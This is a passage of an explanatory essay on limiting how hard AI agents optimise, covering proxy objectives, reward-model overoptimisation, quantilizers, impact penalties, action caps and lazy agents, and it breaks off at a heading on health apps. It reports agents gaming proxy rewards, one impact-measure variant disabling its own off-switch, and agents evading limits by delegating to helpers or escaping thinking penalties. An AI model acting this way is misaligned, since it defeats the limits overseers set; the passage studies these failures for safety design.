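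The damage stops there because, with squares, pushing diversity below zero would free no resources. In the general model, lowering an attribute always frees some. The main theorem needs two further conditions. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Then, for any level of utility, fully optimising the proxy leaves utility below that level if the missing attribute's minimum is low enough. This holds for any continuous proxy that omits at least one attribute and increases with each attribute it includes, however it is optimised.

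The first condition is plausible when each attribute brings less utility per unit of resources as it grows. It fails if two attributes can be traded one for one without limit, because the robot could then move everything from one to the other without changing the total. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises the proxy as far as it can. A system that stopped at the second row of the table would have raised utility from 16 to 20, so the theorem is not an argument against optimising a bad proxy for a short time.

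One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to limit the robot's impact by making it hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a true gain. In the example this would achieve nothing, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units. The robot would also have to protect things that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

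The other remedy is to let the person look at the world at regular intervals and update the proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a minuscule gain in revenue before the first review. The best result the person can guarantee is therefore zero, by switching the robot off at once. A better guarantee requires assuming that the robot is efficient, so that it gives up an attribute the proxy leaves out only to gain something in the proxy. If the proxy also always contains the attributes that currently bring the most utility per unit of resources, utility is sure to rise as long as the world stays close to its state at the last review.

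This guarantee requires a speed limit. Suppose the system can raise revenue and quality by at most 2 each between reviews, and the reviewer switches it off if they have overtaken diversity and well-being. It stops with revenue and quality at 7 or below, where users are no worse off than at the start. At twice that speed, it could raise them from 1 to 5 by the first review and reach the bottom row of the table by the second. The right limit depends on how often someone reviews the system, and nobody has to quantify the harm. But the reviewer must be able to see diversity and well-being, which the designers left out partly because they were hard to measure.

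Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. At each review, the person puts into the proxy the attributes that give the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the robot holds the others constant. In the example, revenue and diversity first move from 1 and 7 to 5 each, which raises utility from 16 to 18. Quality and well-being then do the same, which raises it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges on the best possible state, given some standard assumptions about the shapes of the two functions.

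### How much optimisation is too much?

The learned objective of a language model often comes from a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as a language model optimises a reward model's score more strongly. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so the study treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it.

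In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more optimisation. The usual measure of how far this moves the system from its starting policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows

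true score = d(A − Bd).

A is the initial rate of gain from optimisation, and B is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks at d = A/(2B). For illustration, let A = 1 and B = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from, n | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Ten answers are enough for 83% of the highest possible gain, and the curve is fairly flat near its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully for n up to 60,000.

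The optimizer's curse alone doesn't explain why the true score falls. If the true scores and the reward model's errors were independent and normally distributed, a higher score from the reward model would still mean a better answer on average. The errors must therefore be of another kind, such as very large errors on unusual answers.

For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, the formula was d(A − B log d). Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be unsafe or needlessly strict for another. Adding a divergence penalty to the reward had about the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend heavily on the training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports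 that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, so doing without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Over-optimisation is common in simple reinforcement learning too, but not universal. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs on proxy rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and randomly generated networks of states. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation continued. The drop was less severe when the program gave less weight to later rewards.

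Their explanation is geometric and can be pictured as a walk across a field. The walker should go north but follows a compass bearing of 60 degrees, roughly east-north-east, so each step still takes the walker half a step north. The walker then meets a fence running from north-west to south-east, which represents the limits on what a program can do. Sliding south-east along the fence still makes some progress on the bearing, about a quarter of a step per step walked, but loses 0.7 of a step northward.

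This suggests that if the designer believes the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the program should stop when its progress on the proxy, per unit of change in behaviour, falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. For the walker, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87. The walker progresses at the full rate in the open field but at only 0.26 of that rate along the fence, so it stops at the fence.

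The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. That is a large loss when four experiments in five had no drop to prevent. The rule also needs a bound on how wrong the proxy is, and if the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as with no rule. An engineer who can pay experts to judge a sample of outcomes might estimate θ, but the company that never noticed its lost complaints could not.

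### Fixed and pessimistic selection

Choosing n has the same difficulty. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the potential loss from best-of-n has two parts. One part shrinks as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows with the square root of n, because the reward model has more chances to be wrong. The best n depends on the size of the reward model's errors and on how often the language model writes good answers. Both can vary between prompts, and the user may not know either.

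They propose a pessimistic method that sets a score threshold, discards every answer below it, and picks at random among the rest, with probability proportional to how far each one scores above the threshold. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4. With the caution parameter β set to 1, the threshold is 1.67, and the answers' chances of being picked are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-4 would always pick the answer that scores 4. Raising β lowers the threshold and spreads the choice more widely.

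For any fixed β, taking more samples does not lower the pessimistic method's guaranteed level of performance. If the reward model's typical error is ε, the loss can be as large as about ε^(2/3) for best-of-n, even with the ideal n, and about ε for the pessimistic method with the ideal β. When ε is 0.001, these losses are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on school mathematics problems, using 8,192 samples from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to taking a single answer.

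| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the worst reward model, regularised selection prevented a loss, but its gain of 0.9 is within the margin of error of zero. With the better reward models, it made little difference. Many of the differences on other tasks were not statistically significant either. The comparison also favours regularised selection, because the researchers used its best β but did not tune n. The results therefore show that regularised selection protects against a poorly chosen n, but not how much it would help if n were chosen carefully.

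Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of evidence can support. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models with more data held up better, but had no clean formula for the effect. In the later model, a system that learns from M comparisons and may diverge by at most K from its starting policy can gain roughly in proportion to

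√(the smaller of log M and K).

The limit K should therefore grow with log M. A tighter limit gives up improvement that the data could support, and a looser one risks over-optimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles log M, so 500 times as much data supports only about twice the divergence and 1.4 times the gain.

They tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for the people and much smaller ones as proxies. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score when the comparisons were free of noise, and about 95% to 96% when they were noisy. It held both for best-of-n and for a smoother method that gives higher-scoring answers more weight. For the smallest proxy, a formula using log M fitted almost as well as one using the square root of log M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

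This gives the company a way to set a limit without measuring harm. An agent that learned from 600 rated merges should get less freedom than one that learned from 300,000. But in the experiments, every comparison came from the same reward model that supplied the true score. If staff rate records without looking at the complaints attached to them, more ratings make the agent more confident in the wrong objective.

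### Few actions can still be heavily optimised

All these methods limit the amount of optimisation, which is separate from the number of actions. Best-of-147 and best-of-24-million each send one answer, but in the illustration best-of-24-million loses the whole gain. An agent that makes 100 merges in random order takes many actions but hardly optimises. In the first example of this section, the budget of ten merges strictly limited the agent's actions but still let it search all 100 options for its favourites.

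Limits on effort have a similar weakness. In a comment on Henage's proposal for lazy AI, Jon Garcia imagines an AI that values smiles. It could say friendly words to people or wire up their facial muscles, and laziness would favour friendly words because they take much less energy. But with the database, laziness would favour deleting a complaint, which is far easier than resolving it.

### Choosing at random from the better options

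Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2016 as a way to limit optimisation when nobody can measure the harm. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the merges staff used to make by hand. It ranks those actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to how common each action is in the trusted distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition that also covers ties at the cut-off.

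If q = 0.1, the quantilizer never takes an action from the bottom 90% and takes each action in the top 10% ten times as often as staff did. So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If c(a) is the unmeasured cost of action a, and is never negative, then

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a),

where P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of the action under the trusted distribution and the quantilizer. The expected unmeasured cost is at most 1/q times the trusted level, whatever the costs are and however wrong the objective is. If one merge in 1,000 by staff loses a complaint, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses one in at most 1 merge in 100.

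The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If that distribution is instead a random choice among the 100 merges in the first example, a tenth of the merges are harmful, and they are the ones the agent scores highest. The quantilizer picks from the top tenth by score, so it picks a harmful merge every time. This is exactly the maximum harm the bound allows, so the bound gives no protection.

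Best-of-n has a similar bound. It can choose a harmful answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so the probability of choosing it is at most n times the probability of drawing it in a single sample. Best-of-147 could therefore make it up to 147 times as likely. The ideal version of the pessimistic method caps the increase at a level that depends on β and the range of scores, however many samples it draws.

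*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that receives false reports of its reward in some states. Suppose the reported reward is at least 0.9 in 50 states, and the true reward is zero in at most five of them and matches the report in the rest. An agent that picks one of the 50 at random and stays there gets at least 0.9 × 45/50 = 0.81 on average, while one that goes to the state with the highest reported reward may get nothing. This guarantee is much weaker if the agent can spend only a small part of its time in high-reward states.

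The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q = 0.1, each step can make the harmful choice ten times as likely, so five steps can make a harmful sequence

10⁵ = 100,000

times as likely. A sequence that staff would follow once in a million attempts could then occur once in ten. To keep the total factor at 10 over five steps, the agent would have to pick from the top 63% at each step, and over 1,000 steps from the top 99.8%, which is hardly optimising. A budget of actions helps here because it caps the number of times these factors multiply.

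Quantilizing whole plans would avoid the multiplication. But SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, points out that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations an agent might face, so searching them directly soon becomes impractical.

### Each action is another chance of harm

Risk builds up over separate actions, as it did over the repeated reviews of the invoice archive. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1% for ten actions, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. To keep it below 5%, the company could allow at most 51 actions. If the risk per action could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the limit could be anywhere from about 500 actions to 5, so the company still needs a rough estimate of the risk to set it.

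Limiting the number of actions can reduce risk much more when a harm takes several steps than when it takes one. Garrett Baker, another commenter on Henage's post, gives the example of an AI that needs ten steps to build a bomb and has a 0.1% chance of taking the next step with each action. He observes that with enough actions it is practically certain to finish. If the steps can be spread out among harmless actions, the chance that all ten are complete is 54% after 10,000 actions but about one in ten million after 1,000. The same tenfold cut in actions would reduce the risk from a single-step harm by at most a factor of ten.

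A limit on the number of actions bounds the total harm only if the harm from each action is bounded. If each action can alter one record and no record is worth more than 10 units, five actions can do at most 50 units of damage. If one action can run a script that empties the database, a limit of five still lets the agent destroy every record. The worst-case robot of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell could do unlimited damage in any length of time, so the only safe limit for it was zero.

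### Does a safe limit leave the agent useless?

Baker also objects that an agent under this kind of limit can't do anything particularly complex or clever. Some of the results above support him. Early stopping lost much of the reward, and pessimistic selection with the worst reward model gained almost nothing. The quantilizer's bound also limits good actions. If only one in a million of the plans that staff might try would solve a problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing one that does.

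How much this matters depends on the task. In Gao and colleagues' curve, most of the gain came from the first ten samples. Staff already tidy databases adequately, so an agent that consistently works like their best tenth would be useful. The objection is much stronger for a new scientific problem, where ordinary attempts almost never succeed.

Another approach, from the SatisfIA project, is to ask the agent for a certain amount instead of the maximum. In one of the project's examples, an agent has to get apples from a market that sells them in packs of three. It can average four apples by buying one pack two-thirds of the time and two packs otherwise. More generally, the project proves that an agent with a correct model of its world can achieve any average between its lowest and highest possible averages. There are usually many ways to do so, whereas often only one plan reaches the maximum,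 so the agent can favor safer actions.

Giving an agent a target to meet, rather than a quantity to maximise, doesn't make it safe by itself. An agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could meet that target on average by tossing a weighted coin to choose between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The SatisfIA design therefore looks for intermediate actions and adds general safety criteria, such as keeping changes small. An agent with this design can still go wrong if its target measures the wrong thing. If a database agent's target is ten fewer complaints, it might delete ten complaints, whereas a maximiser would delete them all.

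Baker's other objection is that limiting an agent's optimisation does not solve the problem of inner alignment, which is whether a trained system pursues its training objective. If the limit is part of that objective, the system may never learn it. An action budget with a separate counter avoids this problem, provided the agent can't tamper with the counter.

The company could allow more actions over time by permitting 50, reviewing what happened, correcting the objective and then permitting 50 more. The reviews reduce the later risk only if someone finds the fault and corrects it. Otherwise, 20 such rounds still carry the 63% risk of at least one harmful action. Reviews also can't undo a deletion that no backup covers.

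## Should a limit count actions, their size or their effects?

Suppose the database agent has 1,200 addresses to reformat and can split them into any number of batches. Staff can check a small batch and correct its mistakes, but mistakes in a large batch are harder to spot, so let a batch of s hundred addresses do s² units of harm. Twelve batches of 100 addresses then do 12 units of harm in total. If the company allows only three batches, the agent puts 400 addresses in each. Each batch then does 16 units of harm, so the limit raises the total from 12 to 48 even though the agent takes only a quarter as many actions.

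Now suppose each batch also locks the database while it runs, which adds 5 units of harm whatever the batch's size. Twelve batches then cause 12 + 60 = 72 units of harm and three cause 48 + 15 = 63, so the same limit reduces total harm.

### When fewer actions do less harm

If the agent divides W units of work equally among n actions, and each action does a fixed harm F plus k times the square of its size, then

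total harm = Fn + kW²/n.

This has the same shape as the database's weekly loss, so the harm is smallest at n = W√(k/F), which is about 5.4 here. Five batches do 53.8 units of harm. A limit that lowers the number of actions from N to M reduces the harm only if

F > k × (W/N) × (W/M).

A limit reduces total harm only if the fixed harm exceeds k times the product of the old and new sizes. With a limit of three batches, that product is 1 × 4 = 4, which is below the fixed harm of 5. With a limit of two, it is 1 × 6 = 6, and total harm rises to 82, which is worse than with no limit.

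Suppose an action of size s does harm h(s), where h need not be a square. Doing W units of work in actions of that size then causes total harm of W × h(s)/s, so a limit on the count helps only if larger actions do less harm per unit of work. When harm is proportional to size, the count makes no difference.

All of this assumes that the agent finishes the whole job under any limit. If the company also caps each batch at one unit, three batches do only 18 units of harm, but 900 addresses stay unchanged. Weitzman took the unit of output as given when he compared quotas and prices, but somebody has to choose the unit for an agent.

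### What each unit leaves out

A company could measure how much an agent does by its number of actions, running time, computing use, number of irreversible steps or effect on the world. Here are made-up measurements for four things the database agent might do.

| What the agent does | Actions | Minutes | Computing | Irreversible steps | Records it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects 500 addresses one at a time | 500 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 500 |
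| Runs a script that empties the database and its backups | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Thinks for an hour, then permanently deletes the one contract a court will ask for | 1 | 60 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Asks another program to empty the database and its backups | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first row is harmless, but in every column at least one harmful row has an equal or lower value.

Actions are the easiest to count, but what counts as one action depends on the agent's tools. An agent can also make several tool calls that have only one effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites a finding by Li that leading language-model agents repeat a write in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt is still pending or the request arrived twice. The repeat has no further effect if the receiving system recognises and ignores it, but otherwise a customer may pay twice.

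A limit on running time bounds how long somebody has to watch the agent, but a faster computer gets more done in the same hour, and jobs the agent has scheduled will run after it stops. A limit on irreversible steps targets losses that nobody can repair. But somebody has to decide which steps are irreversible, and that can depend on other steps. For example, deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, and switching off the backups is reversible while the file exists, but doing both is irreversible. Such a limit also ignores harm that staff could undo but never notice.

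Regulators have most often used computing as the unit. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects that training compute is a poor measure of an agent that gets much of its ability from reasoning while it runs. Metering that reasoning is also hard. Little is known about how ability grows with it, and several copies of an agent can search in parallel. An agent can store the results of one run and use them in another, so it isn't clear what counts as a single run. It can also retrain itself on its own solutions and then reach them with hardly any computing. A simpler objection is that a harmful action, such as emptying a database, can take almost no computing.

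Effects are the closest of the three measures to what the company cares about, but a count of changed records treats a changed address the same as a changed contract. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by how large a causal impact they can have, from those that only observe to those that can reshape their surroundings in many ways. Such a grade could help the company decide which agents need a limit. But because it describes what an agent can do, it can't show when a running agent has reached its limit.

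All five meters fail in the case in the last row of the table, because each one covers only the agent itself. The company could add the readings of every program that the agent starts or instructs. That works for programs on the company's own machines, but not for an outside service that the agent pays to do the work.

### Measuring the change an agent makes

An impact measure quantifies how much a plan changes the world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that these measures typically compare the plan with a baseline, such as doing nothing. Armstrong's penalty makes the same kind of comparison.

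*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes one of the best-known measures of an action's effects, attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, and the agent estimates how well it could pursue each one after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the total attainable value after doing nothing. Suppose three auxiliary goals have attainable values of 10, 8 and 6 after doing nothing, and 10, 5 and 3 after pushing a crate into a corner. The differences add up to 6 out of 24, or 0.25. With the paper's default weight of 0.67, the push reduces the agent's reward by 0.17. If walking round the crate changes the values by only 0.5 in total, it reduces the reward by 0.01, so the agent should walk round unless pushing the crate earns at least 0.15 more before the penalty.

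The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. As few as five randomly generated goals were enough to protect the crate. The proposed explanation is that an agent's ability to reach one goal tends to correlate with its ability to reach others.

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the details of the measure. In five small grid worlds, the full version behaved as intended every time. A version that penalised only losses in what the agent could attain disabled its own off-switch, because staying on let it attain more and gains weren't penalised. Another version compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. It rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed, because an intact vase counted as a lasting change. The full version avoids this by comparing, at each step, acting with doing nothing from the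 current state.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post that introduced an earlier form of the method, shows that splitting an action into smaller steps never lowers this kind of penalty and can raise it. If one step lowers an attainable value by 3 and the next raises it by 2, the two steps incur a penalty of 5, while a single action with the same result incurs 1. An agent can therefore reduce its penalty by combining steps whose effects cancel, but it is still penalized for the net change, which makes the measure harder to evade in this respect than a count.

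The post also explains why work done by others is a problem for measures based on effects. An agent penalized for every change in the world has a reason to stop other people from changing anything, while an agent penalized only for its own changes has a reason to get others to make harmful changes for it. Attainable utility preservation is meant to avoid this by measuring what the agent could achieve from its new position. Gaining an obedient helper would increase what it could achieve, so the agent should be penalized for that, provided that its estimates are right.

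The post suggests measuring impact in units of a very small act, such as making one paperclip. The designer can then allow the agent some multiple of that unit.

### A cap on impact or a penalty for it

Even with a good measure, somebody has to decide how much impact to allow. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, analyses that choice (TurnTrout is Alex Turner's name on the forum). Let u be a plan's utility according to the agent's possibly mistaken objective, and I its impact. One agent picks the plan with the highest u among those with I at most R. The other picks the plan with the highest

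u − I/R.

A larger R makes either agent bolder. Both do nothing when R is close to zero and act like ordinary maximisers when it is large enough. To see what happens as R rises, suppose the database agent has five plans.

| Plan | I | u | Values of R at which the capped agent picks it | Values of R at which the penalised agent picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | below 1 | below 2.5 |
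| Merge exact duplicates | 1 | 0.4 | 1 to 2 | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| Merge likely duplicates too | 2 | 0.7 | 2 to 4 | 3.3 to 60 |
| Also reformat every address | 4 | 0.72 | 4 to 20 | never |
| Replace all records with tidy invented ones | 20 | 1 | 20 and above | above 60 |

Every plan that the penalised agent picks at some R is also a plan that the capped agent picks at some R. Suppose the penalised agent picks a plan with impact 2. No plan with an impact of 2 or less can have a higher utility, because it would then also have scored higher on u − I/R. An agent with a cap of exactly 2 would therefore pick the same plan. However, the capped agent can also pick plans that the penalised agent would not pick at any R, such as reformatting every address. Reformatting adds 2 to the impact and only 0.02 to the utility, so at any R high enough to justify it, the catastrophic plan scores higher.

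The plans also come in the same order for both agents, so if the capped agent encounters no catastrophe before reaching some useful plan, neither does the penalised agent.

The penalised agent moves from one plan to a more ambitious one when R exceeds the extra impact divided by the extra utility. It therefore moves from merging likely duplicates to inventing records when R exceeds (20 − 2)/(1 − 0.7) = 60, whereas the capped agent does so as soon as R reaches 20. The penalty delays the move because the useful plan already provides most of the utility, so the catastrophic plan adds little utility for a large increase in impact.

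TurnTrout illustrates these diminishing returns with odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays $20 for one hour, and a newspaper round pays $45 for four. The round averages $11.25 an hour, but its three extra hours bring in only $25 more than mowing, or about $8.33 an hour. The round is therefore the better choice only for someone whose time is worth less than that.

The comparison between 60 and 20 slightly overstates the penalty's advantage, since useful plans also first appear at a higher R under a penalty, and the values of R depend on the scale of u. The ratio between the R at which a catastrophe first appears and the R at which a useful plan does matters more. Suppose there are three plans: doing nothing, a useful plan, and a catastrophe with ten times the useful plan's impact. Under a cap, the ratio is always 10. Under a penalty, it is above 10 only if the useful plan has more than about 53% of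 the catastrophe's utility. If it has 30%, the ratio is 3.9. A penalty therefore gives a wider safety margin than a cap when modest plans achieve most of the available utility, and a narrower one when they don't.

### How far can the allowance rise?

A designer could start with a small R and raise it until the agent does something useful. This is safe if the agent becomes useful at a value of R far enough below the first one that allows a catastrophe. TurnTrout shows how to guarantee this gap for the penalised agent without listing all its plans.

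Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, every reasonable plan has an impact of at most 1, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. Suppose also that the best reasonable plan has 0.3 more utility than the worst. The best one beats any plan that is less useful than the worst reasonable plan once R exceeds 1/0.3 = 3.3, because it adds at most 1 to the impact and at least 0.3 to the utility. A catastrophe has to beat doing nothing, and since it can add at most 1 to the utility and adds at least 10 to the impact, that can't happen until R reaches 10. Between 3.3 and 10, then, the agent picks a reasonable plan. The guaranteed ratio is

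10 × 0.3 = 3,

so a designer who reaches the first satisfactory plan can triple R without meeting a catastrophe.

Knowing that the worst reasonable plan has a utility of 0.4 improves the guarantee. A catastrophe then also has to beat a reasonable plan, which means adding at least 9 to the impact for at most 0.6 more utility. That can't happen until R reaches 15, which is 4.5 times 3.3. (The post calls this "4.5-buffering", but by its own definition, in which tripling is 2-buffering, it should be 3.5.)

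The guarantee is only about ratios, so it doesn't provide a starting value for R. A designer who starts at R = 1 because it is a round number may already have set R high enough to allow a catastrophe. The post recommends starting at the impact of making one paperclip and raising R in steps of that size. It also states that any estimate of the ratio between catastrophic and reasonable impacts will be informal.

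The proofs hold whatever I measures, so they can also be used to test the simpler units. If I is the number of actions, the guarantee requires catastrophes to take at least ten times as many actions as useful work does. The database agent needs 500 actions to correct addresses but only one to empty the database, so counting actions falls far short of this requirement.

In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagines a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which probably involves taking over the universe. He prefers a cap because a penalty wouldn't stop the agent from choosing this plan. TurnTrout replies that utility is bounded between 0 and 1, and that the agent is safe if the conditions of the theorem hold. He adds that, besides the computational reasons to avoid caps, there are good theoretical ones, but he doesn't say what the theoretical ones are.

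The reply works within the model. If u can't exceed 1, any plan with an impact above R has a negative score, which is worse than doing nothing, so the penalty also acts as a cap at R. But bounding the utility can shrink the differences between ordinary plans. Suppose the objective is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the designer divides by the largest possible number to get a utility between 0 and 1. If one plan makes 10⁵⁰ paperclips, every ordinary plan has a utility close to zero. The gap between the best and worst reasonable plans is then far below 0.3, and the guarantee no longer holds. An objective that is satisfied by a hundred paperclips doesn't have this problem, so Hobson's objection still applies to objectives for which more is always better.

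### Would a lazy agent stay lazy?

A limit on impact or effort might also fail because the agent gets something else to do the work. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky give an example in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A very lazy person who could create a much harder-working servant might well do so, since it would mean never working again. Even someone who merely stops when the job is done might find building the servant about as easy as doing the job.

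*Can we just make it lazy?*, a shorter page on the same site, puts this in technical terms: "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A satisficer is an agent that accepts any result that is good enough. It would not object to building an agent that tries harder, or to removing its own laziness if that were easy.

Suppose a job takes 100 units of effort and starting a tireless helper takes 10. An agent that minimises its own effort starts the helper. If the agent's total also includes the helper's effort, delegating takes 110 units, so the agent does the job itself. Stuart Armstrong has made a related point about satisficers. Most have little drive to transform the world, but they lose nothing by doing so. A safe design would have to be "anti-optimised", so that transforming the world scores worse than achieving the goal lazily. This is hard to specify because many minor acts, such as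 starting another agent, can end up transforming the world.

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that training could produce the right kind of laziness. They expect that penalising an AI for working too hard on practice problems would be a superficial fix that fails once the AI is capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler structure for a planner than "push a little, not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder". They present this as a prediction about systems that don't exist yet. The argument about delegation rests on much weaker assumptions, since an agent that can call other programs already has an easy way to pass on its work.

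*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a forum post that describes its own arguments as rough, offers a partial reply. An embedded agent's thinking is a physical process in the world it acts on, so its objective can penalise that thinking. Looking for a way around the penalty also takes thinking, so the agent would be penalised for that too.

The post compares planning to a machine that sells tickets, each with a random value between 0 and 1. The player can cash in only the best one. If the best ticket so far is worth m, buying another adds (1 − m)²/2 on average, so the player should stop once this is no more than the price of a ticket. If tickets are free, the player should never stop. At a price of 0.02, the player should stop at the first ticket worth at least 0.8, which takes five tickets on average.

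Now suppose the tickets are plans, and one plan in 1,000 evades the penalty, for instance by having another computer do the thinking. Such a plan scores higher than any plan that doesn't. If thinking doesn't lower the agent's score, the agent searches until it finds a way to evade the penalty. If thinking of each plan lowers the score by 0.02, about a fifth of the other plans are good enough for the agent to stop searching, and the chance that it finds an evasive plan first is only 0.5%. So even a flawed penalty on thinking makes the agent less likely to find a way around it.

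According to the post, this protection fails once an agent escapes, because the agent then has no reason to limit its thinking and goes back to maximising. If the chance of escape is 0.5% per decision, the chance of at least one escape is 39% after 100 decisions and 92% after 500. The post mentions limiting the number of time steps as one remedy, so a penalty on thinking may also need a limit on the count. A partial escape also weakens the penalty and makes further escapes more likely, which could cause sudden changes in behaviour.

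The chance of an escape depends heavily on how hard one is to find. If one plan in ten is an escape, the chance per decision rises from 0.5% to 36%. If an agent has a button for calling other agents, delegation may be the first plan it considers, and a penalty on thinking then makes it more likely to stop looking for other plans.

### Limiting how long an agent runs unsupervised

Osogami proposes regulating agents by the number of consecutive actions they may take without human involvement. He argued in 2025 that impact measures suit only fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because they depend on observations of the state of the world. Nobody can list the real-world features that would warn of a global catastrophe. But an agent's designers decide which actions it can take, and the agent can observe those actions itself.

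Under the basic rule, agents may take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have a very low risk. They must then stop, or continue only under careful human supervision. Developers would tell a regulator which actions the agent can take, how long its sequences can be, and what evidence shows that shorter ones are safe. Different kinds of agent would have different limits.

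The count could exclude steps with little outside effect, such as producing a single word while reasoning, and include calls to other software and interactions with people or machines. The rule also assumes that each permitted action is acceptable by itself under normal conditions, so the designers would have to remove the script that empties the database. In effect, the proposal limits both the number of actions and the size of each one, and the example of the twelve batches shows why limiting the number alone is not enough.

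The number of actions between reviews measures how long a plan an agent can carry out before anybody looks. If an agent has ten possible actions, there are 1,000 sequences of three and a million sequences of six. Osogami concedes that a longer sequence isn't always more dangerous, but the number of dangerous sequences grows with length. This measure differs from the action rate. An agent that makes 1,000 merges a week with a review after every ten acts more often than one that makes 20 merges a month without review, but its unreviewed sequences are shorter.

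The step from T − 1 to T is the weakest part of the argument. If a harm takes exactly ten actions, even perfect evidence about sequences of nine would not reveal it. The evidence can't cover every sequence either, because there are too many.

The rule also doesn't take into account the state in which a sequence starts. Osogami requires a sequence to be safe from any state that people would normally encounter without the agent. He suggests that the starting state may matter little in practice, but grants that the usual mathematical reason for this rarely holds in the real world. After the first sequence, the agent has already affected the world. If a reviewer misses a small problem, the next sequence starts with that problem in place, and ten reviewed sequences of ten actions could together do what the rule forbids in one sequence of 100.

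Osogami suggests that an agent could track its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit, perhaps because its objective includes the limit. A separate counter would be safer here too. He lists how to make agents halt reliably as an open question.

When several agents work together, he would count their actions jointly, as a graph that shows which actions build on which. A central controller could keep the count, or the agents could report their actions to one another. He has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. If ten agents each stop after five actions, and each happens to build on the previous agent's changes, together they take 50 connected actions on the database, but no agent's counter goes above five.

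## What happened when health prompts and trading orders were limited?

Health apps and trading programs act many times a day, and much of the burden falls on other people. A patient can read a phone prompt in a few seconds but may stop reading them if too many arrive. A trading program can send an order almost for free, but the exchange has to process it and other traders' computers have to keep up. Researchers and exchanges have limited or charged for these actions and recorded what happened.

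### HeartSteps

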